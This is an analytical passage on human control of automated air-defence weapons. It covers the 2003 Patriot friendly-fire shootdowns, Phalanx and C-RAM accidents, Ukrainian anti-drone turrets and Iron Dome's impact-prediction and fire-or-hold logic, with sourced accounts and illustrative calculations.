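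On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Central Command announced the incident on the 25th, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy one.

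Accounts conflict on what the battery was doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that it was preparing to fire at the F-16. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, reports that the crew had left the radar and launcher on automatic while they took cover from Iraqi mortar fire, and that the software apparently recognised the jet's IFF signal. If that is right, Patriot operated for a while with nobody on the loop, and the crew saw nothing and had no chance to intervene. The software would also have identified the jet correctly, and the mistake would have been the pilot's.

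### 2 April: launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before a shot.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from near Karbala to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged itself a target. The reports made everyone more confident that they were detecting the same real missile. The command centre ordered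 two launches, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one F/A-18.

Hawley gives a different account, in which the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it came off standby. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker found no ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

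The two versions can be partly reconciled, because the launch order Central Command described and the request to get ready that Hawley describes may be the same sentence. The Army's own history of the campaign supports the interference theory. It says that signals from the many electronic systems on the battlefield interfered with one another and could have contributed to this shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not say which.

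Neither account gives the time the crews had. According to the Army's history, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7, a rocket with a very short flight.

Putting the launchers on standby was supposed to restore human consent, but it did so only at the last step. Everything before that stayed automatic. Returning a launcher to ready therefore both prepared it and made it fire at whatever currently qualified as a target, but the person giving the order intended only to prepare it. A restriction on automatic fire depends on the crew understanding what remains automatic. The officer in the Dahlgren demonstration knew that the Aegis firing key has the same double effect and used it as a trigger. The Patriot director either did not know what mode his batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

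The second look did not help much either, because the additional people had no independent evidence. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, but each was partly relying on the others, and if the same interference affected both radars, the second report did not confirm the first. Calling whoever was controlling the F/A-18s would have helped more.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

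The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before such approval can be given. Hawley thinks the decision removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against allied aircraft. That percentage describes what happened, but 11 engagements are too few to predict future rates reliably. If they were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

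In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the U.S. Army claims nine intercepts out of nine and says the system undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. It found that the attacking ballistic missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces, and called the missile defence "a substantial success".

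Boese recalls in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that after the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon had to scale back its first reports of near-perfect performance, and that congressional auditors found strong evidence for only about 9 per cent of the reported intercepts. The evidence for the 2003 claims is stronger, because enough other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements.

Critics objected mainly to what the Army left out. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, says Iraq launched at least 23 missiles. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, according to the Arms Control Association, four were out of range and one exploded shortly after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the other nine, though at least three seem to have been heading for places not worth defending. A more serious problem is that Patriot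 shot down none of Iraq's cruise missiles, which fly low and can look like aircraft on radar. Patriot therefore failed to stop these missiles in the same campaign in which it mistook aircraft for missiles and fired at them.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate system could have labelled all nine missiles correctly and still mislabelled a larger number of friendly flights.

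| Friendly sorties mislabelled as missiles | Expected number in 41,000 | Chance of at least one | Share of "missile" labels that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20.5 | Nearly 100% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 98% | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 34% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 99.5% |

A system in the first row correctly identifies about 99.95 per cent of friendly flights, but more than two-thirds of its missile labels are still wrong. The third row matches the two shootdowns. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 800,000 friendly flights for a 95 per cent chance of no shootdowns during the war.

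The requirement for each radar is stricter still, because several batteries could detect the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that the possible observations ran into the millions. If each of 60 batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and two shootdowns would mean an error rate below one in a million. Tests with live aircraft could not practically measure a rate that low.

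These calculations assume that errors were random, but they were not. The Tornado had both a silent transponder and a flight path like a missile's. Suppose, with invented figures, that one friendly flight in 100 has a silent transponder and that one in 100, independently, briefly flies like a missile. Both would happen on about four flights in 41,000. If only a tenth as many flights had silent transponders, that number would fall to about 0.4 without any change to Patriot.

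Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, but Iraq may not have fired any in that war. Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq had launched, which Boese reports, includes ballistic missiles, rockets and a cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, any incoming track that Patriot labelled as an enemy anti-radiation missile was mislabelled, however good the software was. The American F-16 fired the one anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot radar.

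The people who set the parameters had months to do this calculation, which a crew could not have done in a minute. The Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system had nine ballistic missiles to engage in 30 days.

### Why the crews accepted the label

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the trouble to the origins of the automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were unlikely to be there, and a single missile that got through could have destroyed a city. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. The Army first fielded it with guidance that units should not use the automatic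 mode.

That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came away impressed with the system. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but he could not get the Army to act on it. By 2003, Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF board's separate inquiry also found this.

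In 2004, Hawley led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns, after Major General Michael Vane, the head of the air defence branch, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The well-documented difficulty of watching a quiet display for long periods is part of Hawley's answer, but probably not the largest part. Laboratory studies of vigilance mostly concern people who miss a signal, whereas the Patriot crews noticed theirs and acted on it. Boredom may still have contributed earlier, if it left the crews with a poor sense of which friendly aircraft were nearby.

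Automation bias fits the events better, because both crews treated the computer's label as an observed fact, although the computer had only inferred it. The Army already had reason to doubt such labels. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, and that the crews' training and procedures never properly addressed the problem. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and carried out simulated engagements of friendly forces in another exercise in April 2002.

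Training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley and Mares (2007) in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, criticised "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Crews practised air battles by mastering a routine, much as they practised setting up the equipment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions. The RAF board noted that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats, without concentrating on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms.

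Hawley calls the result a "dangerous middle ground", in which the automation is too unreliable to leave alone but does enough of the work that operators lose the practice and awareness they need to correct it. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe the contradiction in automating a task because a machine is expected to do it better than a person, then keeping a person there to notice when the machine is wrong. They count a firing decision as under human control only if it comes from conscious problem-solving rather than habitual agreement with the recommendation. By that standard, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew have to press a button.

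Hawley's study drew on documents, interviews and observation of training. It did not compare trained with untrained crews, or automatic with manual fire, so it could not measure how much each cause contributed. He had also predicted trouble eleven years earlier, so his account partly vindicates his own prediction. But the Defense Science Board separately reached similar conclusions about trust, displays and operator control.

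It is harder to know whether better crews would have saved the aircraft. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado had no IFF reply, poor communications and a symbol showing a missile aimed at them. Waiting would have been right, but it might have killed them if the missile had been real. An expert crew might have known that Iraq was unlikely to have such a weapon, which is the sort of information the software didn't have. Expertise would have been more obviously useful in the F/A-18's case, because somebody needed to remember that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

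### What the Army changed

The most direct fix was Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. This gives commanders the control they wanted from putting launchers on standby, without the danger of ordering them back to ready. It guards well against a repeat of the F/A-18 shootdown but less well against a repeat of the Tornado's, because a crew that believes a wrong label will consent. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how people ordered the USS Gettysburg shootdown after someone had falsely identified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile.

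Efforts to fix identification began with the transponders. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado, and an IFF check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, that training exercises had already shown this, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it. It wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors for returning aircraft. An Army lessons-learned briefing also rated electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Better transponders might not have saved the F/A-18, because if Hawley is right that the track was false, there was no aircraft at the tracked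 position to answer a query.

The Army also gave battalion command posts satellite radios so that they could talk to the headquarters holding identification and engagement authority. It changed the software to classify objects better and match tracks from different sensors. A larger software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, followed, along with a plan to move firing decisions from two people in a battery's van to a fire coordination centre at the battalion, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

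The Army tested this package with soldiers in 2006. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that simulated fratricides were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. The crews had not reached the required standard beforehand, so the test could not separate their mistakes from the software's. It does show that the crews and software together were still making the kind of error the package was meant to prevent. Hawley says the evaluators came under enormous pressure to support a conditional release anyway, on the promise of later fixes.

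He also found an administrative reason why equipment improved faster than training. When an Army test exposes a hardware or software fault, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an evaluator follows its progress. When a test exposes a training fault, the evaluator can only tell the commands responsible, which do not have to reply. After Hawley's team successfully demonstrated a more demanding course, units got extra training equipment but mostly not the course itself, which he considered more important.

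Patriot meanwhile became more complicated. Around 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, concluded from the latest user test that the system needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. His finding concerned a later version of the software, so it gives some independent support to Hawley's view that the training problem persisted after the first round of fixes.

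Hawley noted real improvements by 2017. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, where trainees learned how to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Tests of new software still produced errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot.

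## Phalanx and other last-defence guns: automatic fire within a small area

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force took firing decisions away from Patriot crews, but ships kept Phalanx, a gun that can fire by itself. Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on the same mounting as its radars. It entered service in 1980 and is meant to stop missiles that have got through a ship's other defences. According to *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, 24 allied nations use it.

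The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training manual, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires and checks whether the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer recommends fire and an operator must pull the trigger. Crews control the gun from a local panel or from the ship's combat information centre, and an override lets them break off an engagement.

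### What a track has to do

The tests for automatic fire mostly concern how an object is moving. It must be getting closer, and it must be heading for the ship or still able to turn and hit it. Its speed must fall between a lower and an upper limit, which operators can adjust within the system's bounds. By public accounts the gun does not use IFF, so it cannot recognise a friendly aircraft that passes these tests. The pilot's safety depends on the crew holding fire and on the pilot knowing to stay away from the ship.

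Those parameters would be reckless for Patriot, but they are easier to defend for Phalanx because the gun is effective only to about 1.5 km. A circle of that radius covers 7 square kilometres, while the invented Aegis rule, which reached 25 km, covered nearly 2,000. If harmless aircraft were spread evenly over the sea, the Aegis rule would have to reject about 280 of them for every one that came within the gun's reach.

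The short range also leaves an operator hardly any time to consent to firing. A missile flying at 300 m/s crosses the last 1.5 km in five seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s does so in less than two. A two-second pause for the operator would use up 40 per cent of the first interval and all of the second. The size of the magazine limits how long mistaken firing can last. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), the gun maker's brochure, lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a top rate of 4,500 a minute, which allows about 21 seconds of continuous fire at that rate.

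The original list of targets was also narrow. *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older U.S. Department of Defense description, lists only anti-ship cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft at short range. The current version, Block 1B, can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Navy. Many harmless boats and helicopters move like hostile ones, so their speed and course are weaker evidence of a threat. Block 1B came with an infrared camera and control stations that let operators look at a target before the gun fires. This check is sensible because most of the new targets are slow enough to leave time for it.

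Governments that defend automatic fire often cite Phalanx. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the United States groups it with Aegis and Patriot as weapons for which less human involvement may be more appropriate, because a machine hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner. Deveraux calls this kind of protection a generally accepted necessity and treats it as teamwork between people and machines rather than the use of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive exempts some supervised local defences from its special review.

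Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, criticise air defence systems for making a reduced human role seem normal. The American grouping is a fair example of how that can happen. Speed is an argument for automating all three weapons, but only Phalanx fires within a small area. A government that cites them together extends the acceptance of Phalanx, a gun with a range of about a mile, to missiles that fly many times further.

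A person still has to switch the gun on. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose crew expected no attack and had left Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before its Phalanx shot the missile down.

### Five accidents

Phalanx has also hit things its crews did not mean to hit. In the table, the verdicts on USS Lake Erie and the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri are based on the investigations, while the other three are inferences from what happened.

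| Ship and date | What happened | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USS Antrim, February 1983 | The gun destroyed a practice drone, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor | Procedure: the exercise let the drone come too close |
| USS El Paso, October 1989 | The gun hit a practice drone, fired again as it fell, and struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer | Software, and a procedure that left another ship in the line of fire |
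| USS Jarrett, February 1991 | The gun fired at a decoy cloud and hit the battleship USS Missouri | Software, and probably poor coordination between the ships |
| USS Lake Erie, May 1994 | The gun fired two rounds during maintenance at Pearl Harbor, with no reported injuries | Procedure: sailors had not properly inspected the gun for leftover rounds |
| Yūgiri, June 1996 | The gun shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target | Operator: the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early |

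On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired two anti-ship missiles and the battleship Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false radar returns. The frigate Jarrett was a few miles away with its Phalanx in an automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was hurt, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester dealt with the attack using its own missiles.

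The Missouri was 2 to 3 nautical miles (roughly 4 to 5.5 km) from the Jarrett, well outside Phalanx's effective range. Phalanx rounds can fly about 5.5 km before they come down, so they can do harm over an area about 13 times as large as the one in which the gun is useful. Tests of the target's speed and course take no account of what lies behind it. The same weakness led to the officer's death on the Iwo Jima, where the computer also treated a falling wreck as a continuing threat, which is understandable in a system that judges threats by their movement.

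The gun shot down the A-6 even though a human gave the order to fire. It either locked on to the aircraft instead of the target or followed the tow cable up to the aircraft. The gunnery officer gave the order while the A-6 was still within the gun's reach, and the tracking error would have been harmless if he had waited. Both airmen ejected safely.

Three of the five accidents happened in exercises and one during maintenance, so most of the known harm came from peacetime practice. The accident rate is unknown because there is no count of the hours the guns spent in automatic mode. Still, the five cases suggest that with last-defence guns, stray rounds and wreckage are at least as much of a danger as choosing the wrong target.

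### C-RAM: the same gun above a base

In May 2004 the U.S. Army asked for a quick defence against the rockets and mortar shells that were hitting its bases in Iraq. It mounted Phalanx on a trailer and sent it to Iraq in 2005 as part of C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery, Mortar). A 2012 Army handbook lists seven functions for C-RAM: sense, warn, respond, intercept, command and control, shape and protect. The gun performs only the intercept function. A commander can deploy the warning equipment without the gun to give soldiers a few seconds to take cover.

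A mortar shell is easier to identify than an anti-ship missile, because no friendly aircraft flies like a mortar shell. But shooting one down safely is much harder, since friendly helicopters and drones cross the line of fire and people live underneath it.

The Army responded by adding a human operator, who certifies the target in C-RAM, according to *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012). The operator also has evidence from outside the gun. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) describes equipment that lets the air-defence command system track aircraft reporting their own position and identity within 250 nautical miles. In a 2007 briefing, Raytheon, which builds Phalanx, proposed using the infrared camera to identify visually what the radar has detected.

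How much of this an operator can use depends on how much time the incoming round allows. Hiatt (2010), in *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex*, reports that operators in Iraq had between three and 30 seconds to work out where a round might land and whether the gun could reach it. An operator with 30 seconds can check for a helicopter, but one with three seconds has time only to press a button by reflex, which even the American paper that praises Phalanx counts as little or no judgment.

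The job also involves the kind of monotony that worries psychologists. DVIDS (2009), the American military's news service, describes an operator who had watched the sky for six months, with nothing happening for months at a time, before an alarm sounded for incoming rockets. The alarm meant that he did not have to notice a dot on a quiet screen, but his crew still had to talk to one another quickly. A trainer told Army Technology that establishing communication between the gun crew and the engagement cell was among the hardest parts of certification.

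The other big change was the ammunition. Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges*, on British guns in Basra, explains that the naval weapon fires tungsten armour-piercing rounds, while the land version fires explosive shells that burst on impact or when their tracer burns out. A shell that misses destroys itself before it reaches the ground. This addresses the problem seen in the Missouri incident, although fragments still fall.

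The same trainer cited a kill probability above 80 per cent against mortar rounds. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM hit one of five rockets during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Three of the others landed outside the airfield, and the fourth landed inside without effect. One in five is not a success rate comparable to the trainer's figure, because the gun is working properly when it does not fire at rockets heading for empty ground.

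The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), another paper for the UN talks, calls C-RAM a defensive autonomous weapon, although Kenney describes an operator certifying each target. The paper's better point is that soldiers whose gun has stopped a mortar shell have more time to consider their response, which lowers the risk that they fire back at once and hit civilians.

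Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed a minimum of five seconds for human decisions about lethal force against people, vehicles, aircraft or ships. The proposal excludes C-RAM because physics sets the time available and the target is a projectile already in flight. This reasoning only partly applies to attack drones, which are also in flight, because many are slow enough to give a person five seconds. Crews of land-based Phalanx guns now prepare for drones as well as rockets, and practised at Fort Bliss, Texas, in August 2025 (Morton, 2025, *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise*).

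### Automated guns and interceptors against drones

Ukraine has gone furthest in using automated guns against drones because it faces so many of them. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at it in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret*. The article describes Sky Sentinel, a reusable turret that costs around $150,000, about as much as one of the jet-powered drones it shoots at. Radar points the turret towards a target, a camera picks the target up, and software distinguishes drones from birds and aims a heavy machine gun.

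The turret was still in early combat tests in May 2025. Ayobami (2026) reported in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* that Kyiv had 12 by October 2026 and that they had shot down jet-powered drones. The air force spokesman, Yuri Ignat, said they had a range of a little over a kilometre and were no panacea.

It is less clear who decides to fire. Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described a turret in use with more than ten front-line units. It finds and tracks a drone by itself, and the operator then presses a button to confirm the kill, which puts a human in the loop. UNITED24 Media writes that Sky Sentinel's operator "simply monitors the system", but that sentence is about aiming, so it does not show that the operator is merely on the loop when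 the gun fires.

Ignat said the Kyiv turrets use artificial intelligence to "eliminate the human factor". Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine shoots down Russian jet drones with robotic turrets for first time* reports that he said on television that it had eliminated "human error", which is a much weaker claim and could easily refer to poor aim. None of these remarks establishes whether the Kyiv guns fire without human consent.

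Consent is clearer for a Ukrainian interceptor system, which flies a drone into the attacking drone. Soha's *Ukraine phát triển hệ thống chống UAV tự động*, a Vietnamese report of another Fedorov announcement, says the system automates up to 95 per cent of the interception, from launch to the destruction of the target. That figure is the share of the process that is automated, not a success rate. The operator still detects the target and makes the most important decision, which is to confirm it.

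Newer gun turrets have kept Phalanx's short range more than the other limits that made it acceptable. Each turret reaches no further than Phalanx does, but Sky Sentinel's developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 of them. Thirty turrets with a reach of 1 km could cover up to 94 square kilometres, and they would fire above residents instead of the sea. They also leave debris. The defence expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi explains in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the turrets destroy jet drones on their final approach with clouds of shrapnel. The short-range limit no longer applies to interceptor drones, because they fly out to meet the target.

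Lack of time is now a weaker reason for automatic fire, at least against one drone. A propeller drone at 50 m/s takes 20 seconds to cross the last kilometre, and a jet drone at an assumed 150 m/s takes nearly seven. Either leaves an operator time to press a button, and radar may provide earlier warning. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on many drones arriving together. Interceptors raise a different problem, because they can be in the air long enough for a friendly aircraft to appear after the operator has approved the launch. SRC's *LIDS Family of Systems Brochure* claims that the American anti-drone system LIDS can steer interceptors in flight away from non-hostile aircraft. This is a developer's claim, but the feature is worth having, and no gun can redirect a shell after firing it.

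Guns used against drones no longer have a narrow type of target. Few friendly aircraft dive at a warship like a missile, but birds, light aircraft and a country's own drones can all resemble an attack drone, and Ukraine is flying many interceptors in the same airspace. The operator's button is therefore a more useful safeguard over Kyiv than at sea, provided the operator knows where the friendly drones are.

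## Iron Dome: software that chooses which rockets to ignore

After Hezbollah fired almost 4,000 rockets into Israel in the summer of 2006, the Israeli Defence Ministry asked companies to propose a defence, and Raytheon offered Phalanx. The ministry preferred guided interceptors from Rafael, a state-owned Israeli arms company, according to Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018), which tells the story largely through Rafael's project manager, Chanoch Levin. The defence minister wanted each interception to cost less than $100,000. The Israeli military had observed that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt anyone, so Levin's team decided to save money by not firing at the others.

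The difficulty with Patriot or Phalanx is usually telling whether a track is a threat. Iron Dome's crews can normally assume that a rocket from Gaza is hostile, and their most important engagement parameter is where it will land. Shapir (2013), in *Lessons from the Iron Dome*, counts the ability to select targets on this basis among the system's main advantages.

Iron Dome entered service in 2011. A battery has a radar, a battle management system and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 Tamir interceptors, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS. A battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres.

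### Predicting where a rocket will land

Once an unguided rocket's motor burns out, only gravity and the air affect its path. The radar measures its position repeatedly, and the software fits a curve to the measurements and extends it to the ground. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket launched at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, a 1 per cent error in measuring it produces a 2 per cent error in the distance. For a rocket with a range of 20 km, that is 400 m, which can be the difference between a field and a street. Tracking the rocket for longer reduces the error but leaves less time to stop it.

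The software then compares the predicted impact point with a map of defended areas, which people draw beforehand. Mitchell's *Iron Dome* reports that decision-makers choose these areas for their population or strategic importance, and that the system does not intercept rockets falling outside them. If a rocket is heading for a defended area, the software plans an interception. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that it compares more than 800 possible interceptions for each target within a few seconds, while observing no-fire zones and avoiding friendly aircraft. It then shows the operator the plan it ranks highest.

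This method works best on weapons that cannot steer. In CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023), Moshe Patel, director of the Israel Missile Defense Organization, agreed with his interviewer that manoeuvring weapons make it harder to know what needs intercepting. A drone can turn at any time, so the crew has to decide mainly by identifying it.

### Who approves the launch

Public accounts differ on what the crew does. According to Moment, an automated system makes the whole decision, and the five soldiers in the control trailer only monitor it. Moment writes that the designers left people out because there would be less than 15 seconds to decide.

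Patel told CSIS that the designers originally thought an operator would not have time to intervene, but that operators can. The software recommends whether to fire. An operator can insist on a launch that the software gives only a 50 per cent chance of success, or refuse one that it rates as certain to succeed.

According to a Rafael statement in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Iron Dome’s current capabilities are light years beyond its original design* (2021), operators already had a decision to make at the first combat interception, in April 2011. That counts against the possibility that the two accounts differ because Moment describes the original design and Patel a later version.

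"Lieutenant O", an officer whose Iron Dome battery covered the Haifa area, says in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* that he approves each interceptor launch, sometimes with only three to five seconds to think. When he had longer to decide about a surveillance drone, he asked a superior for permission before shooting it down.

Mitchell quotes Natan Barak, the head of mPrest, which wrote the command software, as saying that the system can run automatically but lets operators intervene. Barak adds that at the shortest ranges there is less than a second to launch. Mitchell also quotes Rafael's project head, who says that after the operator presses "confirm", the software chooses the moment of launch.

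These accounts suggest that Iron Dome normally has a human in the loop but can also operate with a human on the loop. Patel's and the officer's accounts deserve more weight than Moment's on current practice, because Patel is responsible for the system and the officer operates it. Neither account shows how often crews let it fire automatically. Barak's figure of less than a second suggests that crews sometimes have to, unless the operator can consent before the software finishes its calculation.

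### When it pays to hold fire

The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that the rocket will land in a defended area, and H the harm that firing would be expected to prevent if it did. Let c be the price of an interceptor, and s the cost of having one fewer for the next salvo. Firing is worthwhile when

p × H > c + s

Press reports put the price of a Tamir at $50,000 or $100,000. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose c is $50,000 and H, the harm from a rocket landing in a town, is $2 million. Firing an interceptor now does harm later only if the battery runs out, so s is the chance of running out multiplied by the harm from the rocket the battery then can't stop. If that rocket would also hit a town, a 0.5 per cent chance with full launchers makes s $10,000, and a 20 per cent chance with nearly empty ones makes it $400,000. To justify firing, the expected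 harm must therefore exceed c + s, which is $60,000 when stocks are full and $450,000 when they are low.

Suppose also that the town has a long, straight edge and that prediction errors follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 200 m, a rocket predicted to land 600 m outside the town has about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. With a standard deviation of 600 m, the chance is 16 per cent.

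| Predicted impact | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of impact in the defended area | Expected harm | Full stock | Low stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 m outside the town | 200 m | 0.1% | $2,700 | Hold | Hold |
| 600 m outside the town | 600 m | 16% | $317,000 | Fire | Hold |
| 600 m inside the town | 600 m | 84% | $1.68 million | Fire | Fire |
| An empty warehouse worth $200,000 | Negligible | 100% | $200,000 | Fire | Hold |

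When predictions are less accurate, the battery fires more often because the software can no longer rule out a hit on the town. Accurate radar therefore saves interceptors as well as lives. When stocks are low, the battery ignores the doubtful rocket and even lets another one hit the warehouse. Raising the price of an interceptor to $100,000 changes none of the eight decisions in the table, so in this example the number of interceptors left matters more than their price.

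### Launches at gunfire and friendly drones

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired at heavy machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise in Gaza after classifying them as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, blamed "oversensitivity" and said the crew had five seconds to decide, according to Ynetnews' *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. Ahronheim (2018) reports in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* that the military had made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned in Gaza.

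Estimates of the interceptors' total cost range from $500,000 to about $1 million. Ahronheim reports ten interceptors at $50,000 each, Israel Hayom (2018) reports ten at $100,000 each, and Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20 at $50,000 each.

Haimovich insisted that there had been no human or technical error. That is fair to the crew, who had little time and no reason to doubt the label, but someone had chosen the setting that produced it. The battery commander who decided to fire did not correct the mistake, for much the same reason that Patriot crews did not correct theirs in 2003.

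Haimovich also said he would intercept threats in quiet times that he would let through in an emergency. This follows the table's logic, because an interceptor fired on a quiet night is less likely to be needed later. But a false launch has other harmful effects. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross notes that repeated false alarms could slow people's response to real ones. Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions, possibly because the army wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel.

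Drones cause a different kind of mistake, because the crew has to work out whose they are. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, Iron Dome shot down an Israeli Skylark, a small surveillance drone. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021) reports that the Israel Defense Forces confirmed this. The crew had mistaken the drone for a hostile aircraft, according to the Haaretz report reproduced in UAS Vision's *Iron Dome Shot Down an Israeli Drone* (2021). A source told the broadcaster Kan that the drone's operator had not coordinated the flight or answered an inquiry, according to The Jewish Press (2021). If so, the procedures for identifying friendly aircraft had failed too. Drones of this size are very unlikely to carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, according to The War Zone.

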